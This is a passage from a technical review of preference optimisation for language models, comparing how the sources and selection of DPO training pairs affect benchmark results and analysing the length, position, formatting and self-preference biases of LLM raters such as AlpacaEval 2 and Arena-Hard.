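| DPO, best against worst sample | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
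| DPO, pairs chosen by reward gap | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| PPO | – | 5.22 | 69.2% |

A model trained on the best and worst samples scored 7 points higher on AlpacaEval than one trained on the human pairs, with the same loss and number of pairs. Each model's score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so this result is only suggestive, and the further gain from choosing pairs by reward gap is well within the noise.

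The reward model had learned from several preference datasets, so it may have added information that the human pairs lacked. To control for this, the developers trained another reward model only on the labels in WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long answers. The best and worst samples still did better than the original pairs (69.2% to 65.6%), but by a smaller margin than in the earlier experiment.

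Imitation did badly on the Anthropic prompts. *RS-DPO* gives two reasons: imitation uses only one answer in 16, and a single round of SFT can overfit. Both should apply equally to WebGPT, yet imitation reached 71.0% there with the same reward model and beat DPO trained on the original pairs. Something about the Anthropic prompts or the samples must also have mattered, but the experiment does not show what.

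### Better chosen answers or wider gaps

A pair can improve because its chosen answer gets better or because its rejected answer gets worse. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the first matters far more. They start from a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, which holds if each pair's chosen and rejected answers are independent draws:

best model(y) ∝ ref(y) × (chosen(y) / rejected(y))^(1/β)

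Here chosen(y) and rejected(y) are the frequencies of answer y among the chosen and rejected answers. The formula holds without the Bradley-Terry assumption. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the best model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers. Pan and colleagues infer that DPO is unlikely to produce a model much better than its chosen answers.

At the usual values of β, which are below 1, the best model under the formula can give good answers more often than the chosen data does. Suppose good answers make up 50% of the reference model's answers, 50% of the rejected answers and 60% of the chosen ones. At β = 1, the best model gives a good answer 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 98% of the time, because the exponent magnifies the small difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

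Their experiments support the importance of the chosen answer, at least for chat. They used a reward model to sort five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts into tiers, then trained Tülu 3 8B on different combinations of chosen and rejected answers. Improving the chosen answer from the second-lowest tier to the highest, while always rejecting the worst answer, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best answer and changed the rejected one.

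Improving the chosen answer also widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Raising the chosen answers' average reward by 2.2 points while keeping the gap at about 3.5 reward points added 8.7 points to the win rate. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 while keeping the chosen answers identical added 1.4 points. On GSM8K, the same two changes made a difference of less than a point.

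SFT on the best answers alone reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as DPO's 36.5%. The rejected answers therefore added very little to the chat score. They may have helped on other benchmarks, as DPO scored higher than SFT on IFEval (77.4 against 74.1) and TruthfulQA (62.2 against 57.1).

### Learning from weaker models

The best counter-evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). They improved Tülu 3 8B by running DPO on pairs in which neither answer was better than the model's own. They used no judge, and took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Before DPO, Tülu averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks and Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 pairs, which came from much larger models and a GPT-4o judge.

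A toy experiment shows how this is possible. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with 3 headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred 3 headings to 2 raised it to 81, because the model learned to write more headings rather than to write 3. Pan and colleagues' formula allows this kind of extrapolation at small β, but a developer might not want it.

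Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until they matched the trained model's level, but had little effect beyond that. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model even made it worse, perhaps because it learned to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

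This threshold may reconcile the two studies. Many of the older models behind UltraFeedback were weaker than Tülu 3 8B, so Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may have fallen below it. Chat also seems more sensitive than other tasks to the chosen answer. When Geng and colleagues took chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, Tülu scored 15.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% when they used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

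Newer results are less favourable to pairs from two fixed models. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took a dataset of answers written by many models and judged by an LLM. They kept the prompts but replaced each pair with one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model of the same family. Training OLMo 2 1B on the original pairs raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training it on the replacements lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs of models. Six other models also did worse when trained on answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B than on the original data.

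Curci and colleagues blame habits that identify the writer. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that looks only at bullet points, and guesses when they don't settle the matter, will pick the chosen answer 80% of the time:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |0.9 − 0.3| = 0.8

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the trained model can lower its loss by learning a habit that distinguishes the two, such as formatting. Adding prompts does not help, because the same two models write the new pairs. In GSM8K answers from one pair of models, a classifier that saw only formatting could separate chosen from rejected answers perfectly.

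Curci and colleagues did not remove these habits and retrain, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect. As a partial test, they drew the answers from nine models without a judge. This raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B but made no difference for Mistral 7B, and the original data still gave much better results. The habits also don't explain why Geng and colleagues got a 5-point gain on OLMo 2 7B from a fixed pair of Qwen models. The studies' different generators or model sizes could be responsible, as could the length-normalised DPO loss that Curci and colleagues used.

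### The trained model's own answers

Lowering the probability of a rejected answer helps only if the model would otherwise write something like it. Suppose a model makes a certain sign error in 20% of its solutions, and it is trained on another model's rejected solution, which contains a different mistake that the first model makes in only 0.1% of its solutions. Eliminating that mistake would fix 0.1% of the model's solutions and leave the sign error in place, unless the training generalised. The model's own samples are much more likely to contain the sign error. Two samples from the same model also share most of their style, so the preference label is less likely to depend on style differences between models.

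Even when the rejected answers come from the model itself, someone still has to identify which samples are bad. Pan and colleagues studied a version of DPO in which the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones are random samples from the current model. Lowering the probability of random samples affects good and bad answers in proportion to how often the model writes them, so the effects cancel on average. They prove that, when β is small, this version is close to SFT on the chosen answers with a KL penalty. In their test, it scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for SFT.

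Li and Khashabi (2025) made the cleanest comparison for labelled pairs in *SIMPLEMIX*. They used DPO, the same number of pairs and the same reward model for labelling throughout, and changed only the source of the answers. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Source of pairs | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.5% | 24.4% |
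| Other models (off-policy) | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The model itself (on-policy) | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half from each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

Neither source was clearly better overall, but each helped with different prompts. Compared with the other source, on-policy pairs gave Llama a win rate 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding, but about 3 points lower on creative writing and personal recommendations. The reason may be that learning from its own errors helps a model most where answers are right or wrong, while open-ended writing benefits from ideas the model would not have had. These differences are uncertain, because each category is a small part of an 805-prompt test and an LLM rater judged all the answers, including those in mathematics.

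The benefit of mixing is easier to trust because it appeared with both models and on a second dataset. Pan and colleagues also found that mixing helped. Adding 10% on-policy data raised their model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

How developers combine the sources matters too. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that training on pairs that always labelled a stronger model's answer as better than the trained model's own gave worse results than training on purely on-policy pairs. This held even after the researchers dropped cases where the stronger model's answer had the lower reward. They argue that forcing the choice distorts the preferences. In such data, the writer's identity also perfectly predicts the label, so the shortcut Curci and colleagues describe may contribute.

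*CroCo* (2026) reports a stronger advantage for on-policy data. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs of its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, when trained on pairs written by the smaller aya-3B. The same method had worked in 11 of 14 settings when aya-3B trained on its own answers. *CroCo* concludes that the source of the data matters here and its quality does not, which goes a little too far, because answers good enough to improve a 3-billion-parameter model may be too weak to improve a 9-billion-parameter one.

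### Pairs that are too difficult

Even pairs from a single dataset differ in how useful they are. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a pair's difficulty by training DPO models on half of the data, computing their loss on the other half, and averaging the results over three random splits. A high loss means the models still ranked the pair wrongly, or only just correctly, after learning from similar ones.

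Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback worked better than training on all of it for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, and Llama 3 8B's was 24.9%, compared with 18.2%. Raw win rates rose more, by 16.4 and 9.8 points, partly because the selected data led to longer answers. The comparison also somewhat favours the method, because the DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper and Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

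Difficult pairs could be mislabelled. Gao and colleagues tested this on a smaller dataset by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. But if a quarter of those labels had been wrong, reversing them all would have left three-quarters wrong, so the test rules out only widespread errors. Results from models of different sizes are better evidence against mislabelling. A wrong label should mislead a model of any size, but the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

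### DPO stages in open models

Ettinger and colleagues adopted Geng and colleagues' method for Olmo 3 and reported scores before and after the DPO stage. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8 to 75.1 and the AIME 2024 score from 69.6 to 74.6. The MATH score fell from 94.4 to 92.4, a drop several times larger than the usual variation between runs, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 95.1.

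Gains from DPO can also disappear during later training. After a long period of reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model had lost all 9.5 points that DPO had added on AlpacaEval 2. Scores taken after each stage can't show how good the final model would have been without DPO. Measuring that would require running the same reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect of the pairs on one unwanted behaviour. The DPO data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model included 125,000 pairs from a large and a small Qwen3 model and 125,000 pairs that a GPT model had judged. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. Training on only the Qwen3 pairs raised this rate more than training on only the judged pairs. Agreeing with users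 may be another habit that distinguishes the large Qwen3 model from the small one, and mathematics and coding benchmarks would not detect it.

### Comparisons that give each method different data

The choice of pairs can reverse a ranking of methods. In the *RS-DPO* experiment, PPO beat DPO by 4 points on AlpacaEval when DPO used the human pairs, but lost by 3 when DPO used the model's best and worst samples. Readers could misread Gao and colleagues' scores for Mistral 7B in a similar way. SimPO scored 21.5% and DPO 15.1% when each was trained on all the data, but DPO scored 27.1% when trained on only the easy half. Finding out which loss is better would also require training SimPO on the easy half.

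When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models with every loss on the same pairs, the best four losses scored within 1.5 points of each other on Llama 3.1 8B. Changes to the data alone have moved DPO's scores by 5 to 12 points on the same benchmark. Therefore, if researchers train a new method on freshly sampled pairs and the DPO baseline on an old dataset, a lead of a few points is very weak evidence that the new loss is better. The RSO experiment avoided this problem by training each loss on all three sources of pairs.

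Comparing methods on one shared dataset is fairer, but the result may hold only for that dataset. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback answers from weaker models, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 24.9% to 8.9% with SFT but rose to 26.3% with DPO, a gap of 17 points between the methods. On Pan and colleagues' best answers, DPO led SFT by only 0.7 points. Within each comparison, both methods used the same chosen answers.

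## How LLM raters work and how their errors distort a comparison

Most of the chat scores reported so far come from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which use an LLM rater. Random mistakes by the rater make two methods look more alike than they are. Mistakes that favour one method's style can cause the worse method to rank first, and the rater is especially likely to make these mistakes when judging preference-tuned models.

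### From a prompt to a win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval 2 works. The model being tested answers 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into an early chatbot demo. A rater based on GPT-4 Turbo receives each instruction with two answers in random order, one from the tested model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give 60%.

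Other protocols have the rater pick a winner, and some also allow ties. The score then depends on how the researcher counts ties. Suppose a model has 90 wins, 60 ties and 50 losses on 200 prompts. Its win rate is 60% if a tie counts as half a win, 64% if the researcher drops ties, and 45% if ties count as losses.

When the rater sees each pair of answers in both orders, it may pick a different winner each time. Counting these conflicts as ties is convenient, but it mixes them with pairs that the rater called equal in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates the two cases.

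### How AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length

A model can easily raise its raw win rate by writing longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own standard answers by definition. It scored 64.3% when Dubois and colleagues told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Their length correction fits a logistic regression to the rater's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + instruction term)

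The model term is the tested model's general strength relative to the comparison model. The length gap is the tested answer's length minus the comparison answer's, and s is the standard deviation of those gaps. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the verdicts on this model, and the instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less, so a gap of one standard deviation adds 0.76φ and a gap of three adds about φ. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the prompts with the length term set to zero.

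Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0 and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the comparison answers. The rater prefers the model's answers with probability σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model's apparent lead came from length.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of scores from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The low score for concise answers may be partly deserved, since a short answer can leave out something useful. Open models with preference training lost the most places on the leaderboard. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and scored on the best of 16 samples, wrote answers nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's. It scored 34.9% to Claude's 29.0% before the correction, and 30.0% to Claude's 40.4% after it. A Mistral model trained with KTO fell from 33.2% to 29.7%.

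Length control can also remove a real improvement. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that attributes the success of longer answers mainly to the extra information they contain. If DPO trains a model to give fuller answers, setting the length term to zero discards some of that benefit along with the bias.

The correction may be too weak for a model that is always long-winded. The regression estimates φ from differences in length among one model's answers. If they all exceed the comparison answers by a similar amount, the length term is almost constant, and the regression can hardly distinguish a long-winded model from a good one. Dubois and colleagues also added a weak penalty on large values of φ, so in an ambiguous case the regression attributes the effect to the model term. They added the penalty because the corrected score could be manipulated. Without it, cutting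 nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best intact gave a length-controlled score of 25.9%, although the raw score was 3.7%. The penalty reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%.

### How Arena-Hard differs

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts and more verdicts per prompt. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo scored them on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the researchers sampled two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

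The rater first writes its own solution, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, so a large loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It judges every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into scores, and repeating the calculation on random resamples of the verdicts gives confidence intervals. Among 20 leading models, the intervals of 87.4% of model pairs did not overlap, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% for MT-Bench. These percentages measure how precise the scores are, but a rater with a consistent bias can also produce very precise scores.

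An optional correction for style adds each answer's length and its density of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. Li, Chiang and colleagues tested this correction by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style.

| Instruction to the model | Standard score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
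| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

The correction removed the 9-point reward for detail. It also took off 10 points for extra formatting, even though the formatting had hardly raised the standard score. It probably subtracted the typical benefit of formatting, which this model had never received.

### The order of the answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four raters each judged 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and could not declare a tie. The most consistent rater, GPT-OSS-120b, reversed its choice of summary on 24% of pairs when the order changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from choosing at random.

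The same rater can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 329 pairs of summaries, and on 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. A researcher therefore can't measure a rater's position bias on one task and use it to correct results on another.

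Randomising the order of the answers stops position bias from favouring one model on average. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges that its main comparisons instead always showed the reference answer first, so any preference for a position could have shifted all the win rates.

Judging each pair in both orders is better but does not recover the information lost to position bias. Suppose a rater picks by position on 40% of pairs and by content on the rest, where the tested model wins 60% of the time. Swapping turns the position-driven pairs into ties, which count as half a win, so the win rate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60, or 56%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also notes that balancing the order removes the position effect but weakens the measured preference. When one of its raters, Gemma, judged pairs in a single order, it chose the first response about 88% of the time, which leaves little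 judgement of content to recover.

### Lists, tone and length

*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looked for biases without starting from a list of known ones. The researchers searched for features that could explain why LLM raters and people disagreed on some pairs of answers. They then took pairs on which the two had agreed, rewrote answers to change one feature at a time, and counted how often the verdict reversed.

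According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list had the largest effect, reversing 28.6% of verdicts on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. Lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts, and in a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6%.

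Any rewrite might reverse some verdicts, because raters do not always give the same verdict when they judge the same answers again. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that verdicts changed between repeated runs most often when the two answers were nearly tied, and that some raters were about 40 times as stable as others. The difference between the figures for lists and narrative structure is therefore better evidence of a formatting bias than either figure alone.

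Choosing a stronger rater does not eliminate bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested raters for 12 biases and found that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several.

### Raters judging their own answers

A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate quality from bias by comparing answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

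Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from the other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

| Rater | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference (points) |
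|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to spot a clearly better one predicted how fair it was. A score near zero is not always good. Llama 3.2 3B almost never made the same choice in both orders of the answers, so its choices could reveal little preference for any model.

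The baseline averages over many other models' answers, so it can't remove the effect of a rater's preference for the style it writes in. A rater that prefers lists and writes lists would appear to favour itself even if it could not recognise its own answers. The results also depend on the two scoring models. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude's lower scores for them would look like bias. On deliberately hard cases, human experts agreed with the equal-quality labels 79.8% of the time. The breakdown by task is harder to trust, because one Qwen3 model scored 34 to 54 points on each of the three main types of task but only 12 overall.

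Self-preference can change the size of a gap without changing the ranking. Dubois and colleagues had three models rate the same set of answers. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the rater, 15.1 when Claude was, and 2.0 when Mistral Large was. All three raters ranked the models in the same order, and Mistral Large placed both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude above itself. However, methods for training the same base model often finish within 2 points of each other.

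### Why preference tuning is especially exposed

In preference tuning, a model related to the LLM rater may have helped to make the training data, as when a GPT-4 model grades models trained on UltraFeedback. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a rater favours models trained on data it helped to make.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B were trained on each set of answers. The same three models then acted as raters and compared these student models on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The leakage score is the percentage by which a rater's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two raters' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 62% win rate and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 12 points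 above that average, and the score is 24% because 12 is 24% of 50.

With Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. Leakage therefore requires raters with different preferences, and in this experiment Gemini's preferences differed from those of the other two.

The researchers also tested DPO, with GPT-4o and Gemini as raters and Mistral models as students. They first trained the students on human-written answers, then ran DPO on each rater's choices between pairs of answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for SFT on the raters' own answers, so training on a rater's choices apparently passes on less of its preferences than training on its text. Consistent with this, rewriting the students' answers to neutralise their style cut leakage between GPT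 and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The raters could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so they were probably responding to a familiar style.

The effect on a comparison depends on what each method learned from. If one model is trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers and another is trained on GPT-4o's labels with DPO, GPT-4o's grades will probably favour the first. Two models trained on the same labels with different losses should benefit about equally, unless one fits the rater's preferences more closely. The DPO estimate comes from one base model and one pair of raters, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

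A rater's preference for length can also affect the training labels. Geng and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o gave answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote them. They suspect that GPT-4o's preference for length shaped the labels, and that AlpacaEval 2's length correction then lowered the first model's score. A raw win rate has no such correction, so the same preference in the judge would have raised the score instead.

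### Random errors shrink the differences

Suppose people would prefer a model's answer on 60% of prompts, and the rater gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time, whichever answer is better. That is about the accuracy that Spangher and colleagues estimated for their rater. The rater correctly recognises 70% of the wins and wrongly adds 30% of the losses:

observed win rate = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54

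A second model with a true win rate of 55% would score 52%, so a real gap of 5 points shrinks to 2. Such errors pull every score towards 50% but leave the models in the right order, given enough prompts.

With 200 prompts, the standard error of the observed win rate is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 200), or 3.5 points. If the error rate e is known, a simple formula recovers the true win rate:

corrected win rate = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.60

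Dividing by 0.40 also increases the standard error from 3.5 to 8.8 points. The 95% interval then runs from about 43% to 77%, so the model might not beat the comparison answers. With this rater, it would take about 1,300 prompts to match the precision of an error-free rater on 200 prompts.

### Errors that favour one method can reverse the ranking

Suppose a second model writes long, heavily formatted answers, a style the rater is biased towards. People prefer its answers on 55% of prompts, compared with 60% for the concise model above. The rater is 70% accurate on both models, but most of its mistakes on the verbose one favour that model.

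| Per 100 prompts | Concise model | Verbose model |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the model's answer | 60 | 55 |
| Wins that the rater misses | 18 | 10 |
| Losses that the rater counts as wins | 12 | 20 |
| Wins according to the rater | 54 | 65 |

The verbose model now leads by 11 points, although people would put it 5 points behind. With 200 prompts per model, the standard error of the gap is about 4.9 points, treating the two results as independent. With 2,000 prompts it is about 1.5 points, so the wrong ranking looks almost certainly correct. More prompts reduce the sampling error but leave the bias unchanged. The rater's overall accuracy is the same for both models, so it doesn't reveal the bias either.

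Applying the correction for random errors widens the false lead to 27.5 points, because it leaves the concise model at 60% but raises the verbose one to (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 87.5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this failure in real data. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. The answer key put Gemma 4.8 points ahead, but the rater's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the rater's error rates increased the false deficit to 33.0 points. The 95% intervals for both estimates excluded zero, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the sign. The rater judged Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, on which it was barely better than chance.

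### Remedies and their limits

Changing the rater's instructions can reduce its bias, but only partly. Yang and colleagues had four self-preferring models choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. In Li, Sun and colleagues' tests of preference leakage, prompting did not help. Calibration on held-out data worked better, cutting the rater's excess of errors in favour of related models from 17.8 to 7.3.

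A second model can check the rater's work. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had one model inspect another's reasoning before giving the final verdict. The best checker depended on the bias, and a model that resisted a bias well was not necessarily good at catching it in others. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* trains a model specifically to detect bias, and the 8-billion-parameter version raised raters' accuracy by an average of 18.5% in tests of four biases. Both approaches require developers to anticipate the bias. *Auditing the Judge* does more to find biases that developers haven't anticipated, but according to EconoTimes, its regression corrected only about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

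Using several raters makes a comparison less dependent on any one rater's preferences. Li, Chiang and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced self-bias on Arena-Hard. But averaging does not help when most of the raters share a bias. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two pieces of code, one correct but terse and the other polished but with a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers the correct code, but two general-purpose raters prefer the polished code so strongly that the correct code wins only 31% of the pooled comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from the same panel only makes the wrong result more certain. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate a ranking for each rater as well as a consensus, which shows that the raters disagree but not which of them is right.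 Researchers can also report whether their conclusion holds with a different rater. The preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) suggests that it often may not.

Human labels are the most direct remedy, because researchers can use them to measure how the rater errs on each model. Fiedler recommends reporting the rater's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion when the rates differ. In the biology example, a correction that used human-style reference labels for each model fixed the ranking, but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. A researcher comparing DPO with KTO would need people to label answers from both models, which removes much of the saving from using an LLM.

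Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when using the human labels alone is better. Their formula implies that a rater with symmetric errors must agree with people at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited LLM verdicts. None of the seven raters they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met their condition for preferring the correction, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval. For the 70%-accurate rater above, 200 human labels and unlimited LLM verdicts would give a standard error of about 8.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the same 200 human labels alone.

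## Human ratings of preference-tuned models and where LLM raters differ

Human labels can correct an LLM rater's errors, but few papers on preference optimisation collect them. Those that do often rely on a few hundred ratings, gathered by the researchers who developed the method being tested. When two answers are close in quality, a person and an LLM rater typically choose the same one about two-thirds of the time. With that level of agreement, the LLM rater may rank models as people would, or in a noticeably different order.

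### How researchers collect the ratings

The raters are often people close to the researchers. For the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, all students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, and most of them computer scientists. *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (Luebbers, 2025) relied on one master's student and one doctoral student. The RSO study used paid online workers instead. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes from 779 people who had submitted their own data for analysis. These users know what they wanted to learn, but they may not be able to check the statistics.

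Rafailov and colleagues' volunteers saw a Reddit post with two summaries, labelled A and B, and chose the one that better covered the most important points. They could also answer that they couldn't tell, but did so only about 1% of the time. Luebbers's raters ranked four paraphrases of a sentence, and gave the lowest rank to any without the requested kind of change.

Good studies hide which model wrote which answer and randomise the order of the answers. DSArena does both, and reveals the models' names only after the vote. Hiding the names matters most when the raters know the researchers, since a volunteer who recognised the new method might favour it out of goodwill.

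If only one person rates each comparison, nobody can tell a hard choice from a careless rater. Researchers therefore often collect two or more ratings and report how often they match. Raw agreement is misleading when one model nearly always wins. Two raters who each choose model A 90% of the time, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

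kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two raters agree on 85% of comparisons, kappa is only 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scores.

### People and GPT-4 on the first DPO models

Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO, SFT and PPO models, all based on the same 6-billion-parameter model. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. PPO did best at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, so they compared all the other summaries with those PPO summaries.

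GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the concise prompt also told GPT-4 to mark down irrelevant details. Rafailov and colleagues added the concise prompt because, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
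| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People agreed with GPT-4, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| People agreed with GPT-4, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agreed with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues conclude that it is a reasonable substitute for human raters. But people agreed only modestly with each other on the DPO summaries, where agreement mattered most. Given the win rates in the table, their 65% agreement on those summaries corresponds to a kappa of about 0.28, compared with about 0.54 for their 87% agreement on the poor PPO summaries.

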